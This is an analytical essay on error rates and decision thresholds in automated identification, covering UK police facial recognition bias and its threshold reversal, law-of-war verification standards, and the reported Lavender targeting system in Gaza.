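The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023, while it was also working to increase the number of searches. It already had some reason for concern, because its tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The same tests found that a recent update had produced seven times as many correct matches, which helps explain why forces valued the tool.

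According to *Police*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), the National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which the chiefs coordinate, then ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the increase was reversed the following month.

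In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council accepted that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender. But it also recorded the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

Jones answered that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, which seems to be the month of the reversal, but did not mention the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, alongside a consultation on police use of the technology, and said it had acted on the findings. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal within days.

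Outside bodies did not know about the bias for more than a year, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about it only the week before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reported that the regulator then asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". So the police alone chose the threshold, raised it and lowered it again, and nobody outside could have objected at the time.

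### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reuses photographs of the 401 volunteers who took part in the live camera trials of 2022. The laboratory mixed one custody-style photograph of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the set, to see how often the software found them. For another 3,914 searches, it removed the volunteer's photograph, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

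| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

On these figures, a stricter setting looks worthwhile. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses fewer than two correct matches in 100 and removes more than 90% of the false positives. Raising it further to 0.90 removes the rest but loses another five or six correct matches in 100.

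At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white women and zero for white men. People under 42 also had far more false positives than older people. At 0.85, the rate for Black women fell to 1.2%, and the laboratory judged the remaining differences between groups not statistically significant.

At a threshold of 0.80, the software was almost 100 times more likely to produce a false positive for a Black woman than for a white woman, as newspapers reported. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but both groups were much worse off, with false positive rates of 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to which setting is worse. The laboratory likewise notes that a threshold increases the relative imbalance between groups while reducing wrong identifications for all of them.

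The hundredfold gap may also overstate the difference in real searches. The test set contained about 30,000 photographs of each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women account for 1% of arrests and white women for 13%. If the national database has a similar mix, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test set and about 84 times as many of white women. Most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person in the picture, so a search of the national database would add many more lookalikes for white women than for Black women.

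If the pictures were as good as those in the test, 100 searches at a threshold of 0.80 for Black women who are not in the database would then return about 60 wrong candidates, compared with about eight for white women who are not in it. Black women's false positive rate would be closer to eight times white women's than a hundred times, but both groups would have more false positives than in the laboratory.

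The stricter settings also produce a racial disparity. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. The NPCC's higher threshold could therefore have made it harder to identify Black suspects, even as it protected innocent Black people in the database. Forces, however, complained about the total number of leads.

### Why did three quarters of the results disappear?

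At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% cuts the number of searches that return any result from 14,000 to 3,500. No one would expect so large a drop from the laboratory's table, in which moving from the loosest setting to the strictest loses only eight correct matches in 100.

Image quality is part of the explanation. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with faces that filled the frame and eyes about 200 pixels apart, and even the selfies were good. Police searches instead start with CCTV stills, doorbell footage and pictures from social media. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower similarity score than a sharp one, so many correct matches that would score above 0.90 in a laboratory may score below it in practice. The National Physical Laboratory warned that scores vary with image quality and that police might have to adjust the threshold accordingly.

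The custody photographs are not always good either. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of those taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition. In 2017 Paul Wiles, then the biometrics commissioner, had already warned that custody photographs of uneven quality could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

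The other part of the explanation is that many of the missing results were probably wrong, and the stricter threshold was meant to remove wrong results. The national database is about 100 times the size of the test set, so it contains many more lookalikes.

The two explanations have opposite implications, and the published figures don't show which is correct. After the change, the number of searches that returned any result fell from 56 in every 100 to 14. Suppose all 14 included the right person, and the change lost as small a share of correct matches as a move from 0.80 to 0.90 did in the laboratory. Then about 15 searches in every 100 had found the right person before the change, and the other 41 had returned only wrong people, so nearly all the results the forces complained of losing were wrong. If all 56 had included the right person, however, the change lost 42 correct matches in every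 100 searches, and the forces' complaint was justified.

The number of lost matches is somewhere between one and 42, and the police have published nothing that would narrow the range. Scottish figures provide weak evidence about where in that range it falls. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches on the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, and Biometric Update puts its match rate at 2%. If that is the rate of confirmed identifications, most possible matches may well have produced no identification. But the rate may be low simply because Scottish pictures were worse than those elsewhere.

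The forces judged the stricter threshold by the number of searches that returned a possible match. That measure counts a wrong candidate as a success, so any effective attempt to reduce false positives will look like a failure. Police could have run a better test by repeating old searches from solved cases at both thresholds, which would have shown how many known culprits the stricter one missed. They have not said that they did this in the month before the reversal.

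Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raises the question of whether facial recognition is useful only to those who accept its biases. The answer depends on how many correct matches the higher threshold lost, which is the missing number. If it lost one in 100 searches, the reversal is very hard to defend, because the police gave up almost nothing by being fairer. If it lost 40, they had to choose between leaving crimes unsolved and wrongly suspecting people, and that kind of choice ought to be made in public.

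### Which threshold do police use now?

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* suggests it was no higher than about 0.80. At "the operational setting used by police", the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the reference set. In the laboratory's table, that share is 91.9% at a threshold of 0.90, 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80.

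This suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, assuming that the Home Office took its figure from the laboratory's results. The laboratory's choice of settings supports this inference. It chose 0.80 to look for differences between groups in false positives because it wanted a threshold within the range that police use.

The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The laboratory found statistically significant differences by sex, race and age at a threshold of 0.80, and false positives become more common as the threshold is lowered. The "over 99%" figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it does not measure false positives in searches for people who are not. With no threshold, the software scored 99.9% on the same measure, even though every search for someone not in the database returns wrong people.

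More recent figures do not suggest that police returned to a stricter setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, takes its numbers from a police inspectorate report of November 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% that forces were used to before the 2024 change. Better pictures or a different way of counting could account for some of the rise, but a much stricter threshold would have lowered the figure.

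### Are the results only leads?

Officials defend a loose setting on the grounds that the software makes no decisions. Its results are treated as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigator must review every possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. Jones says these safeguards have always been in place. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

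The argument is reasonable if operators reliably reject the wrong faces, because a lower threshold then finds more suspects and takes only more of the operators' time. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the laboratory's 3,513 searches, so a careful operator with a good picture risks little by looking at a longer list. But the laboratory tested only the software, so its report cannot show whether operators reliably reject the wrong faces. Measuring how often people wrongly accept a similar face requires experiments on human reviewers.

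The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because forces would have to recognise a wrongful arrest, trace it to a search and report it. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) spoke for the elected commissioners who oversee police forces. They accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, mentions that an Asian man was wrongfully arrested in January 2026 in a case involving retrospective facial recognition. If that search ran on the national database, the official record of no wrongful arrests was out of date within about two months.

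When the Home Office published the laboratory's findings, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect forces' use of these searches and find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate had already told forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and not to close any investigation before checking its images against the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

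The inspectors' report of November 2026 was much more critical of the police. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which fits the explanation that poor images were causing the police to miss correct matches.

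These findings undermine the defence, which relies on checks that some investigators did not know they had to make. Most officers may well follow the rules. But if 74% of searches return something, about 216,000 searches a year produce a possible match. If officers relied too heavily on the results of even one in 1,000 of those searches, more than 200 cases a year would be affected.

Poor records make it difficult to find out the real number. CaraComp reports that the police do not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Earlier audits had found similar problems. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that in August 2026 the data protection regulator made 107 recommendations to five forces on their use of facial recognition, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in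 part. Among other gaps, the regulator found weaknesses in training, and the defence relies on trained staff.

Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which leaves people who should no longer be in the database exposed to false matches. Ministers had asked whether the bias had affected anyone, but Bot Mutiny reports no figure.

The inspectors also concluded that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced government plans for an independent watchdog. No such body existed in 2024 to review the NPCC's decision to raise the threshold or its reversal.

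### The replacement

The Home Office is responding to the bias by changing the software. By December 2025 it had bought a new algorithm and planned to try it out in police work early in 2026. It has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national facial matching service, after a competition that considered how well each bidder's algorithm performed in tests. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* described that service in 2026 as still in development.

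No public statement shows that the new algorithm had replaced Cognitec's by the end of November 2026. The inspectors' report that month described an algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests forces were still using Cognitec's during the inspection.

It is also unclear who has set, or will set, the new algorithm's threshold. The Home Office says that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This was already partly true of Cognitec's software. At thresholds of 0.85 and above, the laboratory found no significant differences between groups in false positives, though it did find them in correct matches at 0.90. If the new algorithm works better on poor-quality images, forces may get enough leads at a fair setting and have no reason to ask for a lower one. If it does not, they will have the same complaint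 as in 2024, and the Home Office's summary does not name anyone who would have to approve a change.

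## What error does the law of war allow in choosing targets?

The law of war sets no permitted error rate. Its main rule on choosing targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object such as a school. The United States and Israel never ratified the treaty. However, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the treaty.

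The wording suits a commander deciding whether to attack one bridge. An error rate means little for a single decision, but it matters for a decision support system, which applies the same rule to thousands of people.

### What does "feasible" mean?

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf reads this as requiring an army to carry out a check if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages. The check may cause delay, take up staff time, endanger the army's own troops or make the target more likely to escape. He does not say how much weight to give hours of delay against lives, so two honest commanders could disagree about whether the same check is required.

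The law makes an unusual concession by letting an army cite cost as a reason for not checking a target more carefully. Cost can never justify deliberately attacking civilians, and Wolf notes that an attack without the extra check must still meet the law's minimum standards for telling fighters from civilians and for limiting harm to bystanders.

Lawyers disagree about what an army may consider when choosing targets. Tal Mimran, an Israeli international lawyer who has taken part in deliberations over targets proposed by software, argues in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow* that protecting one's own soldiers is a legitimate consideration. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. That seems right when the army chose the pace, but less clearly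 so when an enemy attack forces it.

Automation also makes careful verification more feasible, unless the army uses all the time it saves to produce more targets. According to Mimran, one Israeli system generates about 200 proposed targets in a week to ten days. The same work would take 20 to 30 intelligence officers around 300 days, or 30 to 45 officer-days per target. If an army put even a tenth of the time saved back into checking, it could give each target at least three days of an officer's attention.

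### What if doubt remains?

Gary Beckett, a retired American F-15 pilot, told AFCEA that he had seen people from the air with something over their shoulder and could not easily tell whether it was a rocket launcher or a farming tool. Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person counts as a civilian when there is such doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally have a civilian use.

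The presumption that a person is a civilian also makes statistical sense. If 1% of a city's adults are fighters, an adult about whom the army knows nothing has a 99% chance of being a civilian. It is harder to decide how much doubt should trigger the presumption, because some doubt always remains and a literal reading would prohibit almost every attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable for the attacker to believe that the target was a combatant.

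In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians. It revised the manual in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither version states the allowed error as a percentage.

The feasibility rule limits how much checking an army must do, and the presumption determines whether it may attack despite any remaining doubt. If the doubt is still substantial, the attack is unlawful even when the commander has no practicable way to check.

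### Where errors enter

Wolf divides software-assisted targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them, since careful work at one stage is useless if another is sloppy. A familiar example is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a different building.

The first step is legal qualification, in which officials decide which classes of people or objects an army may attack, such as all active members of an armed group. If they wrongly include the group's civilian employees, even software that applies their definition perfectly will put civilians on the target list. Testing the software would not reveal the mistake, because the testers would check its answers against the same definition.

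The army then chooses a method, such as having analysts work by hand or with software. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for software to produce more false positives. If it did, the army would need to justify choosing the faster method.

The next step is to choose the features used to recognise a member of the class. Some features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, themselves make a person a lawful target, while others are only proxies. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Against fighters who hide among civilians, an army has to combine many weak proxies, as Israel's Lavender software reportedly did with frequent changes of phone and address. Wolf also warns that a system trained where most fighters belong to one ethnic group may treat that ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and so wrongly flag civilians in places where everyone belongs to that group.

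During classification, the software applies the features to each person and a human accepts or rejects the result. The human can judge whether the result looks plausible or check something the software did not use. Finally, the army has to identify and locate the person it has classified. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform does all this at once, but an army that picks names from a database has to find those people afterwards, perhaps by tracking a phone that someone else may be carrying.

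Errors at different stages add up. If the classification and the location are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in only 81% of cases.

### Finding half the targets with 99% certainty

Wolf imagines a system that flags only people who show every feature it looks for. A flagged person has a 99% chance of being a real target, but the system misses half the real targets because they don't show every feature. Flagging people who show 90% of the features would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Wolf calls the 1 in 100 chance of error a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged people who are not real targets.

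Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose a district has 100,000 people, including 1,000 fighters. The strict rule flags 500 fighters and about five civilians. The looser rule flags another 300 fighters and 75 civilians, so each person it adds has an 80% chance of being a fighter. Now suppose both rules are used in a quieter district of the same size, with only 100 fighters, where fighters and civilians behave as they do in the first.

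| Fighters in the district | Features required | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 800 | 80 | 9% |
| 100 | All | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 80 | 81 | 50% |

The 99% figure therefore holds only at the first district's base rate. If a commander applied the looser rule in the quieter district, half the people on the resulting list would be civilians.

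The average also overstates accuracy for the least certain targets. In the first district, the looser list is 91% right overall, but only 80% of the people added by loosening the rule are fighters. The presumption of civilian status applies to each person, so the army has to justify attacking someone who is 80% likely to be a fighter, and it can't rely on the near-certain cases higher up the list to do so. Under the cost rule, that attack is justified only if wrongly killing a civilian is at most four times as bad as leaving a fighter alone. If the army requires 99% certainty, wrongly killing a civilian can be up to 99 times as bad.

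### Does an army have to measure its errors?

Wolf treats establishing the false positive rate as the first possible precaution, because the other decisions depend on it. If the rate is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the protocol prohibits. If the rate is lower, the commander needs to know it to judge whether an improvement is worth making. Halving the errors on a list of 1,000 names spares 100 people if two in ten names are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong.

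Wolf calls measurement a possible precaution but does not claim that the law always requires it. Article 57 does not mention testing. It concerns the target, so an army could argue that it meets the duty by checking each name independently, however bad the software is. Measurement is also hard because someone has to establish who was a fighter, often among people who are hiding the fact or are already dead.

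The argument for a duty to measure the error rate is stronger when the software's score is the main evidence. On Wolf's reading, "feasible" requires a commander to weigh the benefit of a check against its burden, which the commander cannot do without knowing the error rate. In 2000 the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that a commander must have an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. It is hard to call a system effective if nobody has evaluated its output. A rough measurement need not take much work. If analysts investigated a random 100 names from a list and found ten civilians, the true share would probably lie between about 5% and 18%. An army with time to generate thousands of names can do this, so the better view is that Article 57 requires it in such cases, although no court has said so.

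The same duty can also arise from Article 36 of the protocol, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines how that review applies to AI. The review may cover even software that only advises. AFCEA quotes Mimran, who is broadly favourable to Israel's system, as classing it as a "means of warfare" because it forms part of how the army fights. If he is right, states must review such a system before using it, and a reviewer could hardly judge whether it separates fighters from civilians without knowing how often it fails.

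### "Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty"

Some governments have written down how sure their forces must be, but in words rather than numbers. The American rules for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required soldiers to have "positive identification" before firing, meaning reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target.

President Obama set a higher standard in 2013 for drone strikes and raids outside active war zones. Forces needed near certainty that they had identified the right target, that it was present, and that no civilians would be hurt. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), the department that nominated a target was the first to determine that attacking it would be lawful.

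These standards have changed with each president since. Just Security's *Targeted Killing Under Trump* described how President Trump asked in early 2017 for proposals to change policy restrictions that went beyond international law. Later that year, Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that the requirement on the target's presence had been lowered to reasonable certainty, while near certainty about civilians remained. But Common Dreams (2021), citing the New York Times, reported that rules for particular countries often kept near certainty for women and children but required only reasonable certainty for adult men.

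President Biden restored the near certainty standard in October 2022 in his *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. Trump rescinded that memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his earlier rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive in February 2025 easing limits on air strikes. American strikes in Somalia then became much more frequent. The Reiss Center on Law and Security notes that the reasonable certainty standard has also come up in the campaign of lethal strikes on alleged drug traffickers.

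A president can make these changes alone and in secret. The public saw the 2017 rules only in 2021, after the New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for them. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* argues that those rules left agency heads to propose and take action, and let the president quickly give them more freedom on request.

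Whether a president may lower the standard depends on what the law already requires. The White House (2017) said the United States often holds itself to higher standards than the law requires, and a government can drop a voluntary standard whenever it likes. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues, however, that the law of war itself may require something close to near certainty in the situations the 2013 guidance covered. This is plausible because, away from a battlefield, soldiers are usually in less danger and have more time, so more checks are feasible, and most people nearby are civilians. If the argument is correct, the legal duty stays the same even when a president relaxes the policy.

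### Should the standard be a number?

American intelligence analysts translate some of these words into numbers. Their writing standard, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, equates "nearly certain" with a probability of 95% to 99%. It has no entry for "reasonable certainty". The strike rules do not refer to this standard, but if "near certainty" in those rules meant the same thing, up to one strike in 20 could hit the wrong target.

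Wolf wants the commander to quantify false positives and missed targets and weigh them against each other, at least for systems that produce scores, but he does not say what probability is enough. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that no fixed figure can be right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. This resembles the cost rule, with a different threshold for each target. An uncomfortable consequence is that a civilian loses some protection if he resembles a valuable target.

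Others object to quantifying these decisions. Human Rights Watch warns that statistical inference is replacing the qualitative judgements that the law requires. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) raises a related worry about what she calls "quantification logics" in decisions about harm to bystanders. She stresses that commanders must exhaust their precautions before they weigh those harms.

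The critics are right that a score of 90 describes people who share certain features, and that a commander may have information about this particular person that the software lacks. But refusing to write down a number leaves the threshold to whoever configures the software. A number is most defensible as a ceiling on error. An army would not use a system whose measured share of wrong flags was above, say, 5%, and a high score alone would never justify an attack.

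### The wrong person and the people nearby

Armies use civilian casualty limits to help apply a separate rule in Article 57, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Estimates of bystander deaths normally assume that the target is correctly identified.

If p is the probability that the target really is a fighter, and n is the number of bystanders the strike is expected to kill, the expected number of civilian deaths is

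n + (1 − p).

The expected military advantage also shrinks, to p times what it would be if the identification were certain. For a man alone in a field, n is zero. If each such target has an 80% chance of being a fighter, 100 strikes would kill about 20 civilians, though every file would list zero expected civilian deaths. No casualty limit would catch this, because the missing term, the chance that the target is a civilian, never adds more than one death per strike.

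Misidentifying a building is worse, because it also distorts the estimate of bystanders. Planners who mistake a school for a barracks will not count the children inside. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* discusses an Iranian school that American forces struck in 2026, reportedly because outdated data still marked it as a military base. An internal American report blamed human error rather than the technology. The post questions whether the two can be clearly separated, because such systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

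Different people approve the risk of misidentifying a target and the risk of killing civilians. In American practice, intelligence staff build the case that a target is what they think it is, and a commander validates it. The standards are in a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, which Aftergood (2016) publicized in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. Senior commanders or political leaders set the casualty limit in the rules of engagement, and a strike expected to exceed it is referred up the chain of command. A strike on a doubtful target with nobody nearby may therefore need only a junior commander's approval.

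Neither procedure clearly covers whoever sets a software threshold. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* identifies this as one of the few places where the law of war refers to a human decision-maker. The wording plainly covers an officer who approves a strike. An official who set the threshold months earlier may have affected more lives, but it is harder to say that he planned any particular attack.

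### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

The Pentagon has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before use. The weapons must pass realistic tests and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need.

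The directive comes close to setting an error tolerance but gives no figure. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of the missing figures, which the directive calls "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

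Decision support mostly falls outside these rules. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and this exclusion seems to cover stand-alone software that analyses intelligence and proposes names. A weapon with a built-in function that shows its operator possible targets counts as semi-autonomous, so it has to meet the testing rules but does not need the senior review.

Even if the directive covered targeting software, its definition of error would poorly fit the kind of error that decision support produces. An "unintended engagement" is mainly the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If software wrongly lists a farmer as a fighter and a commander approves the strike, the commander did intend to hit that man. It could also be said that he intended to hit a fighter, and the text does not settle which reading applies.

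In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* said the update should cover software that selects targets and directs force. But its proposed definition still applies only to systems that can attack without further human intervention, so it could exclude a tool whose every recommendation needs a signature. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found it unclear how AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would be classified, and pointed out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition.

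A Senate bill would extend that phrase to the planning of attacks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill does not spell out what the judgement would involve. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. However, the 2023 directive does not require anyone in that chain to know how often the tool is wrong.

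## What error rate was accepted for AI-selected targets in Gaza?

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly tested its targeting software, found that about one in ten of its selections were wrong, and used it anyway. The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and worked with AI that finds targets. The army denies much of what they say.

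### A score for almost everyone in Gaza

The software, called Lavender, learned from data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, people could score higher if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

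The army wanted such a list because it had changed its policy on whom to attack. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after someone had checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October it decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, including tens of thousands of junior members whom it had not routinely tracked.

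Once Lavender had selected people, a program called Where's Daddy? tracked them and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings and other sites to bomb. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. The one-in-ten figure applies only to Lavender.

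### 10%, 3,700 people or 0.16%

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists, which until then had only been an aid. Officers said that from then on they had to treat a selection almost as an order, with no requirement to look at the intelligence behind it.

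The test was good in one respect. The staff sampled people Lavender had flagged, so the result directly estimates the share of flags that were wrong, with no need to adjust for the base rate. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. If 10% of those flags were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who were wrong | 10% |
| Number of people wrongly flagged | 3,700 |
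| Share of all Gaza's civilians wrongly flagged | 0.16%, or 1 in 600 |
| Share of civilian men wrongly flagged, if a quarter of residents are adult men and the software flags nobody else | 0.7%, or 1 in 150 |

An officer deciding whether to bomb a house needs to know what share of the people the software selects are civilians, because that is the average chance that the man he is about to attack is a civilian. The false positive rate is the share of all civilians whom the software wrongly selects. Here it is 0.16%, so a spokesman could truthfully say that the software leaves more than 99.8% of civilians alone. That rate is close to the 0.1% that the College of Policing considers acceptable for street cameras, where an error usually leads to a short conversation.

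With a sample of 300, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the true number of people wrongly flagged could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The sample also had other problems that were more serious than its size.

### What the sample could not show

It is unclear what the staff counted as a correct identification. +972 Magazine describes the check as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct identifications, more than 10% of the list were civilians.

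The same loose definition may also have shaped the software. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the software more likely to flag other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. Douglas found the same labelling problem with borderline tumours.

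Lavender also made errors when phones changed hands. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Gazans changed phones constantly during the war, so a name that was correct when checked could lead to the wrong man a week later. Nobody has said whether the 10% included any such errors.

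The list also changed after the army had approved it. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the figure of 37,000 depended on where the army set the threshold. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the software began to list police officers and civil defence staff. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the staff checked a list of 20,000 people and 2,000 of them were not militants, so the test result was 90%. If the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, and only 70% of those were militants, the longer list would contain 7,100 people who were not militants, or 19%, while the test result would still be 90%.

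The estimate of 3,700 may therefore be too low. But it counts people on a list, and the army did not attack everyone on it. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it ended around the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another source said tens of thousands of people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. Both accounts can be true only if the army tracked many people it never bombed. Without a count of strikes on people from the list, nobody can say how many civilians died because Lavender had flagged them.

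### Who lowered the threshold?

In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said of the procedure, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He stressed that people made the final decisions. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, also interprets the officers' accounts to mean that Unit 8200 set Lavender's criteria and loosened them in the first weeks of the war.

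B. said, however, that demand for targets determined the threshold from day to day. "They really shouted at us," he said of the pressure to find more. Another source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

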